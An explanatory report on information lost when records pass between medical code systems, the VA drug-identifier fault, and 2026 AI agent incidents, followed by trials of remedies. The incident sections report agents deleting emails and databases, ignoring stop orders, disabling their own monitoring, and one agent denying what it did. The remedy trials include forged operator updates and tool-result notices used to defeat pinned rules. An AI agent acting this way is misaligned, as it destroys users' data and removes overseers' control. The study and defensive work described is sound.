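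Records have to move between these systems because each serves a different purpose. A hospital may describe a diagnosis in SNOMED CT but bill for it in ICD. Researchers who notice a possible side effect in MedDRA reports may want to look for it in hospital records, which mostly use ICD. When American hospitals switched from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM in October 2015, anyone following patients across that date needed a map between the two versions.

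### Codes with no equivalent

Senior, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of SNOMED CT Grouper Accuracy and Coverage*, used SNOMED CT to sort the diagnoses in an American health system's records by specialty. One ICD-10 code in the records means "Encounter for pre-transplant evaluation for chronic liver disease". SNOMED CT had no comparable concept, so the map translates the code to "patient encounter status". The new code is valid and true, but it omits the liver disease, the transplant and the evaluation. Software that searches the translated codes for transplant candidates would miss a patient with this diagnosis code.

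Doctors checked 869 diagnoses from 50 patients. Of the diagnoses that the software had assigned to a specialty, 96.8% were in the right one.

Many of the gaps arise because the two systems have different purposes. ICD has to classify every visit, including visits by people who aren't ill, and it has leftover categories such as "other complications, not elsewhere classified". The meaning of a leftover category depends on which other categories exist, so it has no natural counterpart in SNOMED CT. ICD also has reading rules that its labels don't show, such as the rule that "and" means "or" in "Blindness and low vision".

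Drug codes are similarly hard to map. Papez, Moinat and colleagues (2021), in *Transforming and evaluating electronic health record disease phenotyping algorithms*, converted the records of about 500,000 British heart failure patients to the OMOP model. Only 62.5% of the drug codes in use had a match, but the unmatched codes were rare, so 93% of prescriptions were converted. Either figure alone would mislead a developer. Codes often went unmatched because the British entry was too specific or too general for any target entry. For example, the target vocabulary listed plain "aqueous cream" only as an ingredient of other products.

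Only 54% of laboratory result fields mapped. Much of the shortfall was harmless because many of the unmapped fields were empty in the original.

### Many codes become one

The United States government published official maps, the General Equivalence Mappings, for the switch to ICD-10-CM. Each entry has a five-digit flag that indicates, among other things, whether the match is exact or approximate, as *Entropic measures of complexity in a new medical coding system* explains. *Mapping ICD-10 and ICD-10-CM Codes to Phecodes* (Wu, Gifford and colleagues, 2019) reports that more than 90% of entries in the 2009 map from ICD-10-CM back to ICD-9-CM were approximate.

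Most of this was unavoidable. Hao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*, count 99,130 codes in a recent ICD-10-CM and 17,564 in ICD-9-CM, so at most 18% of the newer codes could each have their own older code, however careful the mapmakers were. The flag at least warns the reader, as long as the software keeps it.

The Charlson comorbidity index shows what merging does to a medical definition. The index scores patients on 17 conditions, such as dementia and kidney disease, to predict their risk of dying within a year. Fortin, Reps and Ryan (2022), in *Adaptation and validation of a coding algorithm for the Charlson Comorbidity Index*, translated its ICD codes into SNOMED CT and back again, then looked for codes that had appeared or disappeared. Of 5,343 codes, 695 (13%) didn't match:

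| Cause | Codes |
|---|---|
| Several ICD codes share one SNOMED CT concept | 560 |
| The ICD code is retired and has no map entry | 123 |
| The map leads to a concept that is not specific enough | 12 |

Clinicians judged 138 of the 560 merged codes to be useful additions to the index and the other 422 to be noise. For example, one SNOMED CT concept for kidney disease due to diabetes also covered diabetes caused by drugs or chemicals, which the original index left out.

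In the most worrying example, which is in the smallest group, an ICD code for heart and kidney disease *with* heart failure mapped to a concept for heart and kidney disease. The code for the same condition *without* heart failure mapped to that concept too, so readers of the translated record could not tell which patients had heart failure. SNOMED CT had a better concept, but the map did not use it.

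In the British records, merging codes raised the share of patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) from 49.6% to 53.3%. Several general practitioners' codes mapped to the same SNOMED CT concept, including some outside the original definition of the disease. The conversion therefore added 18,819 patients who did not meet that definition to the COPD group, and lost only 13 who did. Coverage is a poor guide to whether meaning survives. These errors occurred even though nearly 98% of the general practitioners' codes in use had a match, while average laboratory values did not change despite poor coverage of laboratory codes.

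Nestor, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in transformation*, measured both for 585 ICD codes related to the kidneys. Three kidney specialists compared the label of each code with the label of its target:

| Target | Codes with a match | Matches rated good |
|---|---|---|
| Phecodes (broad groups for genetic research) | 95% | 22% |
| SNOMED CT | 35% | 99% |

The specialists rated 39% of the Phecode matches poor, and one Phecode had absorbed 51 ICD codes. Merging was linked to lost meaning, but the link was no longer statistically clear once the researchers accounted for the fact that codes in the same group share a target. Of the 20 codes that had a Phecode to themselves, 60% were also rated poor, so a target can be too broad even if only one code maps to it.

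The 35% for SNOMED CT, which comes from a general medical thesaurus, depends on the choice of map as well as the vocabulary. OHDSI's map, which Hao and colleagues used, gives a SNOMED CT concept to 98% of all ICD-10-CM codes. Some of that extra coverage probably comes from broader concepts such as "patient encounter status".

### Retired codes and local habits

A correct map can become wrong when the code systems change. Dymshyts (2024) checked 599 of OHDSI's shared definitions of patient groups against later releases of its vocabularies. At least one relevant change affected 343 of them, and 630 of the concepts they used had lost their status as standard concepts. Some changes improved the maps, but a definition that keeps the old concepts can still miss patients. In the Charlson study, however, the 123 retired codes made no difference because no patient's record contained one.

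Hospitals also write codes that are not on any official list. The ten most common unmapped ICD-10 codes in the British hospital data all had a valid beginning and an invalid last digit. For example, the hospitals had written W19.9, but the official code for an unspecified fall is W19. Papez and colleagues left W19.9 unmapped rather than shorten it to W19, because the shorter code might have lost detail and falls had little to do with heart failure. An agent that receives such a code must also choose between omitting it and possibly distorting its meaning. If the patient is at risk of falling, the shorter code would be much better than nothing.

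Even national editions of the same coding system need to be mapped to each other. *Transferability of a US claims-based machine learning model for ATTRwt-CM identification* describes an attempt to apply an American model for detecting a rare heart disease to German records. Of 946 German ICD-10 codes, 721 matched an American code exactly and 119 matched on the first three characters. The researchers had to inspect the other 106 by hand.

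### Missing links in the hierarchy

A correct code can still lead to a wrong answer if the vocabulary is missing a link between concepts. A search for a SNOMED CT concept normally includes everything filed under it, so a search for arthritis of the knee should find people with osteoarthritis of the knee. The September 2023 American edition was missing the link between those two concepts. When Hao and colleagues ran the search on the records of about seven million people, it found 47,552 patients, but would have found 660,907 with the link in place.

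The researchers had 407 expert-confirmed missing links of this kind. They report that the missing links significantly reduce the share of patients found, but because that share can't exceed 100%, their test shows only that the loss is not zero. The loss varies widely. One missing link hid 93% of the knee patients, while another hid 3 of 33,249 patients with an unsteady gait. The loss is also smaller in broader searches, which reach most of the same patients by other routes. Searches for the knee concept and everything above it found an average of 87% of patients.

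False links make searches return patients who don't belong in the results. A search for one type of brain aneurysm returned 345 patients, 340 of them only because of a false link.

Agents rely on the same links. Without the link between metformin and biguanides, an agent would not apply a rule about biguanides to the woman's prescription.

### Side effects and laboratory tests

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating MedDRA-to-ICD terminology mappings*, found that existing maps covered only 27% of MedDRA's main terms, partly because the two systems have different focuses. Almost none of the sampled unmatched terms on product faults, social circumstances and medical investigations had a relevant ICD counterpart. The existing matches were often loose. Clinically trained reviewers examined 1,804 of them and accepted 51% as exact. In another 42%, the MedDRA term was broader, as when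 "drug abuse" was paired with "opioid abuse". A safety researcher who used that match would look for drug abuse in general only among opioid users.

The reviewers also found exact ICD matches for 56 of 2,400 terms that the thesaurus had left unmatched, so a term with no listed match may still have an equivalent.

Problems with LOINC start before any translation. One code combines six properties of a test, including what it measures, how, and in what kind of sample. *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units* points out that a laboratory's records rarely hold that information in one place. *Encoding laboratory testing data* compared the codes at five American medical centers with those the test manufacturers recommended and found that they differed for 136 of 331 tests (41%).

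The study did not assess which code was correct, so the 41% is not an error rate. The *LIDR White Paper* from APHL, an association of public health laboratories, notes that the manufacturers' codes were often just more detailed. It also cites a survey in which laboratories chose the right code for common blood-clotting and heart tests about 80% of the time. Fewer than 5% of the invited laboratories replied, so the true rate could be quite different.

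Even a harmless difference in codes could matter for the metformin order. Suppose the pharmacy's server searches for a new kidney test under one LOINC code, but the hospital's laboratory files the result under a less detailed one. Both codes are defensible, but the server finds nothing and blocks dispensing. Two tests can also correctly share a code and still give results that are not interchangeable, according to an abstract in LOINC's own files.

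### Agreement between human coders

Two experts who map the same code independently often choose different targets. In *Mapping the categories of the Swedish primary health care version of ICD-10* (Vikström, Skånér and colleagues, 2007), a doctor and a health-information specialist mapped 972 categories to SNOMED CT in three rounds. They compared results and added rules after each of the first two rounds. Their agreement rose from 69% in the first round to 83% in the third.

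Written rules evidently help, though most of the gain came after the first revision. The remaining disagreement came partly from the vocabulary. SNOMED CT has separate concepts for an inborn anomaly of the digestive *system*, *tract* and *organ*, and the Swedish and English versions of ICD-10 differ in which of these words they use.

Each coder rated at least 85% of her own matches as completely faithful to the original category, but the two coders picked the same concept only 77% of the time over the three rounds. Where they differed, some of the choices were near-synonyms, so both could be acceptable. Still, a coder's confidence in a match was a weak predictor of whether a colleague would choose the same concept.

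Agreement was by far the lowest, at 23%, for codes that describe a person's contact with health services rather than a disease. The liver evaluation is a code of this kind. *A unidirectional mapping of ICD-8 to ICD-10 codes*, a Danish study, also gave this chapter some of its lowest scores, while infections and tumors mapped well. In a handoff, standard codes are therefore likely to convey the woman's diabetes better than the condition on her prescription, "awaiting a pharmacist's confirmation," which resembles a contact with health services much more than a disease.

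### When errors disappear in the average

Despite these failures, translating codes seems to have little effect on the results of medical research. In *Effect of vocabulary mapping for conditions on phenotype cohorts* (2018), Hripcsak, Levine and colleagues took nine sets of ICD-9-CM codes that researchers use to identify patients with particular conditions. They translated the sets into SNOMED CT, applied them to translated records and compared the resulting patients with those the original codes identified. The differences were small overall. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, automatic translation produced errors of up to 10% in four of the sets, while mappings that people designed using medical knowledge produced errors below 0.5%.

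Wu and colleagues' own study supports this. They identified patients with chronic diseases before the switch to ICD-10-CM and looked for the same diagnoses afterward. The diagnoses were missing for about a quarter of the patients. The researchers read the records of 30 of these patients and found that the map had not caused the loss in any of them. Typically, the patient had not returned or had seen only a specialist in another field. A sample of 30 can't rule out that the map caused up to about 10% of the losses, but gaps in what doctors recorded clearly mattered more.

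The accuracy of a code mapping depends largely on how carefully it is made. *Translating and evaluating historic phenotyping algorithms using SNOMED CT* tested a shortcut on 276 British disease definitions, replacing each hand-picked list of codes with a single SNOMED CT concept and everything beneath it. This was possible for 257 of them, but only 29 selected exactly the same patients as the original lists, and about half had an F-measure above 0.9.

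Whether an error matters also depends on what the reader wants to know. In a set of a million records, a map might wrongly add 1,000 patients to a condition. If 300,000 people have the condition, the count is off by 0.3%. If only 100 have it, 1,000 of the 1,100 patients in the translated group are there by mistake.

In one set of 2013 records in the Charlson study, the average score was 3.60 with the original codes and 3.75 with SNOMED CT, and the two versions predicted deaths equally well. Fortin and colleagues reasonably conclude that the translated index works. But in the same records, translation raised the number of patients with long-term complications of diabetes from 54,233 to 66,637, and clinicians had judged most of the extra codes for that condition to be noise. A researcher who wants an average can ignore this difference, but software that checks each patient for diabetic complications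 would identify 12,404 more people as having them.

An agent handling a prescription is in the second position because it has one patient, and errors in other records can't cancel out an error in hers. The next section describes errors of this kind, wrong medication identifiers in American veterans' records. If the map drops her heart failure diagnosis, a safety check for drugs that are dangerous in heart failure won't flag them, however accurate the map is on average.

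### Language models as clinical coders

Two paper titles from 2024 show an early dispute about whether language models can do this work. One, cited in *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (Yock, Cao and colleagues, 2026), calls language models "poor medical coders". The other, cited in *KREL* (2026), a newer coding method, calls them good medical coders "if provided with tools". The models in both papers have long been superseded, but Yock and colleagues tested the claim about tools on more recent models.

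The task was to read a hospital discharge summary and list the correct ICD-10-CM codes, out of more than 70,000. Professional coders had supplied the correct answers. One test used 150 summaries, chosen so that rare codes would count as much as common ones. A second used 153 summaries involving injuries, where the rules require several codes that fit together. If a patient breaks a wrist in a fall at home, for example, the coder has to record the fracture, the fall and the place.

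The study compared a conventional classifier trained on the same hospital's records, a language model in a fixed sequence of steps, and an agent that could search the official index, tables and guidelines as it liked. These are the F-measures, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the language model:

| System | All codes: rare | All codes: common | Injury codes: rare | Injury codes: common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
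| Trained classifier | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Fixed sequence | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Agent with tools | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Same model, no tools | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

Using tools roughly doubled the score on rare codes. The fixed sequence scored even higher on rare codes but failed almost completely on injuries, because it could not go back to the index after finding the first code. No system was best at everything, so a hospital that chose by average score could end up with a system that rarely codes falls.

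One of the agents' two main kinds of error was missing codes that never appeared in their searches. On the injury summaries, these made up between 66% and 86% of the missed codes, depending on the type. Codes for the place of an accident were especially easy to miss because the guidelines require them but nothing in the summary prompts a search. Similarly, in the metformin case, nothing in the message prompted a question about the allergy.

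The second kind was poor judgment. Depending on the model, only 36% to 56% of submitted codes were correct. The software blocked any code that had not turned up in a search, so the agents could not submit invented ones. But they had looked up 74% to 95% of the wrong codes in the official list before submitting them. Checking that a code exists, or even that an agent has read its definition, therefore catches few of these mistakes.

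One variation comes close to an experiment on handoffs. The researchers deleted only the prompt's instruction to code the cause of an injury. Claude's scores barely changed, but GPT-5.2's score on common injury codes fell from 0.32 to 0.09, although the sample was small and the margins of error were wide. Both models could still look up the rule in the official guidelines, but GPT-5.2 apparently needed the instruction in its prompt.

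In another variation, the agents received the trained classifier's suggestions. These helped GPT-5.2 on rare codes but made Claude perform worse, because it searched less on its own and spent its effort checking the suggestions.

The scores probably understate the models' ability somewhat, because the professional coders sometimes recorded conditions that the summary doesn't mention. The study also predates the strongest models of late 2026, and developers are working on better methods. *LearnActCoder* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a memory of its past errors, and *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (2026) examines further training of the models.

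### Mappings made during a task

Assigning a code to a long document is in some ways harder than translating one code into another, so an agent that maps a drug code will not necessarily be wrong half the time. But the low error rates in cohort research don't apply to it either, because they come from maps that specialists wrote down, tested and corrected. Fortin and colleagues had clinicians vet the SNOMED CT concepts behind every mismatch. An earlier SNOMED CT version of the index, made with less checking, differed from the original much more than theirs did.

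An agent without a mapping table may choose a target on the spot. For example, if the hospital adds a new metformin product and the pharmacy agent finds no entry for it, the agent might pick the closest name in the pharmacy's list. That choice may be good, but it exists only in the agent's working text, so pharmacists can't review it and later releases won't correct it. The next agent to meet the same code may also choose differently.

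A fixed map also has a weakness, because it translates a code the same way in every context. It sends every pre-transplant liver evaluation to "patient encounter status", even when the doctor's note next to the code gives the reason for the visit. An agent can read that note. It could also translate its chosen code back, as Fortin and colleagues did, and notice that the result no longer mentions a liver. This check would catch many merged codes, but not errors that cancel out in the translation back.

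The agent can do neither if it receives only the translated code. Nestor and colleagues stress the need to trace a translated diagnosis back to its source, and the same applies to a handoff. If the handoff includes the original code and its wording along with the translation, a later agent or a pharmacist can still discover that the tablets were meant to be modified-release.

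## Incidents in deployed systems

From October 2020 to April 2023, computers at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) stored wrong drug identifiers for about 120,000 patients. The errors came from a fault in the software that sent the records, unlike the routine map errors in the previous section. The VA's older hospitals used the identifiers to check new prescriptions for dangerous combinations. No AI agent took part, but as in a handoff between agents, one system wrote a record and another acted on it.

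### Wrong drug identifiers at Veterans Affairs

In October 2020 the VA began to replace its old record system with a commercial one, now owned by Oracle Health. By mid-2022 five sites used the new system, while 166 medical centers still used the old one. Veterans can seek treatment at any VA site, so both systems send data to a shared database, the Health Data Repository. VA OIG's *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues* (2024), a report by the department's Office of Inspector General, describes how this should work:

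1. A clinician at a new-system site prescribes a drug, and the new system sends the prescription to the repository with a number that identifies the drug.
2. The patient later visits an older site, where another clinician orders a second drug.
3. The older system fetches the stored numbers and checks the order for interactions, allergies and duplicates.

The numbers are arbitrary, so a wrong one looks just like a right one. The first step failed for some prescriptions that went through the VA's mail-order pharmacy, which fills about 80% of outpatient prescriptions. When the pharmacy processed two or more prescriptions together, the new system could send the wrong number, and different drugs ended up with the same identifier. Patients still received the right medicines, and the new system's own records were correct, so nobody at the new sites had reason to suspect a problem.

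On 31 March 2023, a clinician at an older site prescribed a drug for a patient previously treated at a new one. The software warned that the drug interacted with one the patient was already taking, but staff could see that it did not. Specialists traced the fault that same day to the link with the repository, and Oracle Health installed a patch on 7 April. By then the new sites had been sending wrong identifiers for almost two and a half years.

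A false warning exposed the fault. The same fault could also have suppressed a real warning. That more dangerous error would have been less likely to be discovered, because a clinician who sees no warning has nothing to question.

The patch corrected only new messages, so the stored identifiers stayed wrong. About 67,000 of the 120,000 patients had also received care and prescriptions at older sites. In November 2023 the VA's pharmacy council reported that it had withdrawn a request for Oracle Health to resend the data. It chose to let the errors expire, since VA prescriptions last no more than a year. But according to the VA's written reply to the Inspector General, a script marked records inactive only after 485 days, so the last wrong identifiers would remain in the database until August 2024, 16 months after the patch.

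### Further faults and one patient's case

While investigating the identifiers, VA staff found that the new system was also sending duplicate or incorrect information about drugs and allergies, and leaving some out. Drugs that a clinician had stopped could appear as current at older sites. Allergy warnings could fail to appear, or appear for the wrong drug.

The VA could not determine whose records were affected, so it treated everyone who had a drug or an allergy recorded at a new site as at risk. This group included 190,000 people with a prescription and 126,000 with an allergy. Since 68,000 people had both, the total was about 250,000. All of them were exposed to the faults, but the number whose records were wrong is unknown and could be much smaller.

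The messages had no place for some of the missing information. According to the VA's reply, the interface specification covered the dispensing of a drug but not later changes, such as a clinician stopping it or the prescription expiring. A message could follow the specification exactly and still leave a discontinued drug looking active. The pharmacy's dispensing tool in the metformin case had a similar gap, since it had no argument for a condition.

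In *Statement of Deputy Inspector General David Case*, Case (2024) told a House subcommittee about a patient with a traumatic brain injury who took prednisone to replace a hormone that the body no longer produced enough of. Untreated, this deficiency can become life-threatening. In spring 2023 the patient entered a residential program at an older site. The data available there did not include the latest prednisone prescription, which was about a month old. An earlier prescription appeared to have ended at least three months before, so the staff did not order more prednisone.

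According to the Inspector General's report, a pharmacist reviewed the patient's medicines before admission, and a nurse practitioner reviewed them on the day of admission. The patient answered some of the questions with "I don't know", and the spouse who normally helped with the medicines did not take part in the pharmacist's review. The software gave a false interaction warning, which the nurse practitioner overrode.

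On the fifth day the patient became withdrawn and then angry, and told a nurse that they needed more prednisone. The nurse said it was not on the medication list. The patient explained that they had to take it for the rest of their life, and found the active prescription on a phone. A local emergency room supplied the drug, and the patient returned to the program that evening.

The list left out a current prescription, so the treatment appeared to have ended. A separate read-only viewer would have shown the prescription, but only to someone who thought to open it.

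### Why the faults went unseen

Oracle Health had tested the link, following a plan from the VA office in charge of the new system. The tests covered the transfer of data from the new system to the repository, but nobody checked what a clinician at an older site would then read. A full test would also have needed a case in which the mail-order pharmacy processed several prescriptions together, because the identifiers went wrong only then.

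At the VA's site in Columbus, Ohio, a single word caused a loss of this kind. After reviewing a patient's medicines, nurses selected a button labeled "complete", thinking it recorded that the review was complete. The button instead marked the medicine order as complete and made it inactive, without notifying the clinician who had prescribed the drug. Nurses unintentionally canceled more than 1,000 orders for nearly 550 patients.

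After the identifier fault was discovered, the VA told clinicians at older sites to check prescriptions by hand, instead of relying on the automatic check, for patients who had been treated at a new site. Each drug took several steps to check, and some veterans take 20 or more. VA leaders had no process for confirming that clinicians did the checks. The VA later replied that every site had acknowledged receiving its safety notice, but this showed only that the notice had arrived.

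The planned warning to patients was also weak. A draft letter mentioned "some issues" with how the systems "communicate with each other" and asked patients to bring their medicines to appointments in the original containers, but it did not mention the risk of harm. In October 2023, a leader at one site told the Inspector General that the site had taken no action on the plan because it was unclear whether it was final.

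### What is known about harm

The prednisone case shows that missing data interrupted at least one patient's treatment. As of the Inspector General's March 2024 report, the VA did not know whether the wrong identifiers had harmed any of the 67,000 patients who had used both kinds of site. At Columbus, none of the pharmacy safety reports that the Inspector General linked to known faults or usability problems was rated as major harm. But those reports are weak evidence that patients were safe, because Columbus used the new system and the faulty checks were at the older sites.

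The VA OIG's web page for *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues* lists all nine recommendations as closed and implemented, with closure dates from November 2024 to August 2025. The recommendation to correct the data closed in February 2025, and the one to review patients for harm closed in May 2025. The page does not include the results of that review, and closure means only that the Inspector General accepted the VA's actions.

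The wider program still had problems. Nextgov's *VA watchdog lists EHR modernization as a major management challenge* (2026) reports that 32 of the Inspector General's recommendations remained open as the VA prepared to resume installations in April 2026. In August, Baumgartner (2026), a member of Congress, wrote to the VA about open recommendations from audits of system performance and scheduling. A case manager in Spokane, where the VA first installed the system, told The Spokesman-Review that every update had "unintended consequences". None of this shows that the identifier fault has returned.

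### The Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 after one program passed data to another in the wrong unit. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), software on the ground recorded small thruster firings in pound-seconds, although the interface specification required newton-seconds. The navigation software therefore underestimated the effect of each firing by a factor of 4.45. For the first four months of the flight, the navigators could not use the files because of format errors. Engineers fixed the format, and within a week the navigators saw signs that the contents were wrong, but they pursued the discrepancies by email instead of through the formal reporting process. Tracking from Earth revealed little of the error because most of the thrust was at right angles to the line of sight. The spacecraft's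 own software used the right units and sent its results to Earth, but the navigators did not learn this until long after launch. The investigators found no sign of an end-to-end test of the ground software. The orbiter came within about 57 km of Mars instead of the planned 226 km, and it could not have survived below 80 km.

### The OpenClaw inbox

The best-known case of an AI agent losing an instruction involves OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete. Willison (2026) reproduces her account, in which she told the agent "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well in a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered context compaction, and she says the agent lost the instruction during compaction.

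Yue's screenshots show the agent running commands to delete everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. She told it three times in three minutes from her phone to stop, but it continued, and she had to run to the computer to stop it. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails and Goldman (2026) reports that it deleted the entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails.

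The screenshots are good evidence that the agent deleted emails and ignored orders to stop, but the only published support for the cause is Yue's own account. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports that she "believes" the larger inbox triggered compaction. CoClaw, a website about OpenClaw, notes that the product material it reviewed does not independently confirm this. The summary the agent worked from after compaction would largely settle the cause.

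Another possible cause is a leftover instruction to "be proactive". Yue had earlier deleted all the instructions of this kind that she could find in the agent's files, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she might have missed something and had not worked that part out. Such an instruction could have encouraged the agent to act even if the summary had kept her order to wait.

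Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her later messages, since she sent those while it was deleting emails. Perhaps the program held them until the model had finished its current work. According to TechBriefly, the agent later admitted violating her instruction and saved a new rule. The admission is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can easily produce a confession once a user describes the mistake.

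Still, her explanation is plausible, since agents in the experiment by Wang, Zhang and colleagues sometimes broke an almost identical instruction after compaction but never before it. If she is right, her weeks of successful testing could not have revealed the problem, because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

### Other agent incidents in 2026

Other widely reported incidents have different stated causes, although one involves an instruction that agents interpreted too broadly:

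| Incident | Stated cause | Support for that cause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw deletes email, February | Compaction dropped an instruction to wait | User's account |
| DataTalks.Club loses its database, March | The agent was trying to delete duplicates it had created by mistake | User's account |
| PocketOS loses its database, April | The agent guessed which environment its command would affect | Founder's account and the agent's own explanation |
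| OpenAI agents weaken safety monitoring, reported in October | The agents took routine instructions as permission | Company report |

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds with a single call to a cloud provider. The founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent to explain and published its answer. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* summarizes that answer as saying the agent had guessed the scope of its command incorrectly instead of checking it.

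The agent also wrote that it had violated every principle it was given. If so, the principles lost their force rather than being omitted. But the agent wrote this after the deletion, and a model's later explanation may not match the process that produced the command. A record of the model's context just before the deletion would be much better evidence.

TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* describes the DataTalks.Club case, in which a new website shared infrastructure with the organization's course platform. The founder was using Claude Code, which deleted the platform's live database while trying to clean up duplicates. The cloud provider restored the data. The problem seems to have been confusion about which items were duplicates, and nothing in the account suggests a forgotten rule.

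ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers the October disclosure. In this case the instructions stayed intact, but the agents read them as permitting more than OpenAI had intended, and one agent later denied what it had done. OpenAI could not satisfactorily explain the behavior. A company can inspect its own agents' records, so its report may be better evidence than a user's recollection, but the company also decides how much to publish.

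Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, reports that another OpenAI incident involved the removal of an "obligation to be subservient". Removing a rule is different from losing it in a summary, but an agent that later works from the edited text would also lack the rule.

Access to internal records does not guarantee quick detection. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes two incidents that OpenAI rated "critical" but did not discover or disclose until months later.

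### From cases to rates

One well-documented case can show that a mechanism occurs outside the laboratory. The VA case shows that wrong identifiers do, because specialists traced the errors to particular software instructions and new prescriptions had correct identifiers after the patch. The OpenClaw case is weaker evidence because nobody has published a comparable check of the cause.

A loss can go unnoticed when tests show that part of a system works but don't cover the step where the meaning changes. The VA's tests stopped at the repository, NASA's engineers apparently never tested the ground software from end to end, and Yue's test inbox never filled up.

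A collection of cases cannot show how often meaning is lost when agents exchange tasks. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list from an organization that evaluates AI systems, contains 44 incidents and grows as METR finds more. The incident rate depends on how many agent tasks these came from, and would be about one in 227,000 for 10 million tasks or one in 227 million for 10 billion. The list covers agents that deliberately acted against their users' intentions, so an agent that lost an instruction by accident may not qualify.

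Many losses never become incidents. In Chen's compaction experiments, agents that had lost a rule still avoided the forbidden action more often than not. At the VA, investigators could count the patients with wrong identifiers because the data was in one database, but they could not count the warnings that failed to appear.

Publicity and disclosure rules also affect the number of reported incidents. An alignment director who loses her email to an AI agent makes the news, but the same accident might go unreported if it happened to someone else. OpenAI published its first reports under a new disclosure framework in September 2026, so a rise in published incidents since then could reflect greater openness as well as worse behavior.

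## Trials of remedies

Researchers have tried to reduce these losses by changing the handoff record, the receiver's instructions, the software around the agents and the way agents question each other. Most trials measured one remedy under conditions that suited it, so their success rates are hard to compare.

### Repairing the record

Sun and colleagues tested the most direct remedy, restoring what a record has lost. They took 64 handoff records from their office tasks, 61 of them with a softened or incomplete blocker, and ran each through two executor setups. The executors recognized the blocker in 6.2% of runs and chose a forbidden action in 85.2%. When the researchers inserted all four parts of the blocker (stop, prerequisite, authority and fallback), recognition rose to 99.2% and forbidden actions fell to zero.

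To see which part mattered most, they generated new records for the same tasks and added one part at a time, with 64 episodes for each row:

| Added to the record | Records still damaged | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.3% | 81.2% |
| Prerequisite | 89.1% | 73.4% |
| Authority | 81.2% | 21.9% |
| Fallback | 89.1% | 10.9% |
| Stop | 73.4% | 0% |
| All four | 0% | 0% |

Keeping only the stop prevented every forbidden action, but keeping only the prerequisite prevented very few. "Recent kidney test recommended" preserves part of the prerequisite, which is the least useful part to keep.

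The executor's instructions made only an explicit blocker binding, which probably favored the stop. The fallback result is also hard to interpret because the researchers replaced the record's recommended action when they added the fallback, so the executor may have just followed the new recommendation.

The researchers copied the missing parts from the original task, where they knew the blocker was correct. The experiment therefore shows that a complete record works, but not how a hospital agent would notice that its record is incomplete.

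### Checking before the action

Sun and colleagues also left the 64 records unchanged and varied only what the executor was told. A mild prompt to check for visible authorization cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%, or 2 of 128 runs. A stricter prompt, a simulated permission lookup and an instruction to request human approval each cut them to zero. In all these runs, 95.3% of the records were still damaged.

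These versions also showed the executor the proposed action and some fallbacks, which may have helped. Every task contained an unresolved blocker, so an executor that refused everything would have scored perfectly. The test therefore can't measure how often such a prompt would delay an order a pharmacist had already approved.

An agent can take the right final action and still leave a bad record that others may read. Suppose the pharmacy agent checks for authorization and holds the metformin order. The note still reads "recent kidney test recommended", and an agent on the next shift that isn't prompted to check for authorization could dispense the tablets. The damage matters less if the system discards the record after one agent reads it once, but a great deal if the record goes into a shared memory or an audit file, or if the developer later replaces the receiving model. A developer who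 tests only final actions would not see the difference between these cases.

A check in a tool's code doesn't depend on the agent following a prompt. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, tested such checks on three sets of agent tasks. In one set, an airline's agent could cancel a flight that the passenger had already taken, because the rule against this was in the prompt but not in the cancellation tool's code. When the rules were only in the prompt, in 20% to 78% of tasks agents broke rules that code could have enforced. Code checks eliminated a large class of these violations, and agents completed at least as many tasks as before. One possible reason is that a blocked call returns an error, which gives the agent a chance to try something permitted.

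### Pinning rules during compaction

Chen tested a remedy for rules that disappear during compaction. The program that runs the agent copies each rule into a protected area, leaves that area out of the summary and reinserts the rule word for word after every compaction. It also checks that the rule is still there. Without repeated reinsertion, violations in Chen's tests rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction.

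With pinning, the seven models broke no rules in 189 episodes, whereas they broke rules in 30% of episodes after ordinary compaction. The pinned rule took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. Pinning didn't make the agents overcautious. They completed 99% of 84 permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague inside the company, compared with 90% when the rule was in the ordinary history.

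Putting the rule in the system message worked equally well, but only the agent's operator can do that. A third approach, a prompt labeling outside material as untrusted, left violations at 43%, about the same as with no defense. Such a prompt cannot restore a rule that the summary has already dropped.

Chen also looked for ways to defeat pinning, with 60 episodes for each:

- Pinning the rule among 15 irrelevant ones caused no violations.
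- A notice in a tool result that the rule no longer applied caused violations in 2% of episodes.
- A forged update from the operator, placed in the recent messages, caused violations in 17%. Labeling the pinned rule as impossible to override reduced this to 10%, a difference small enough to be chance.

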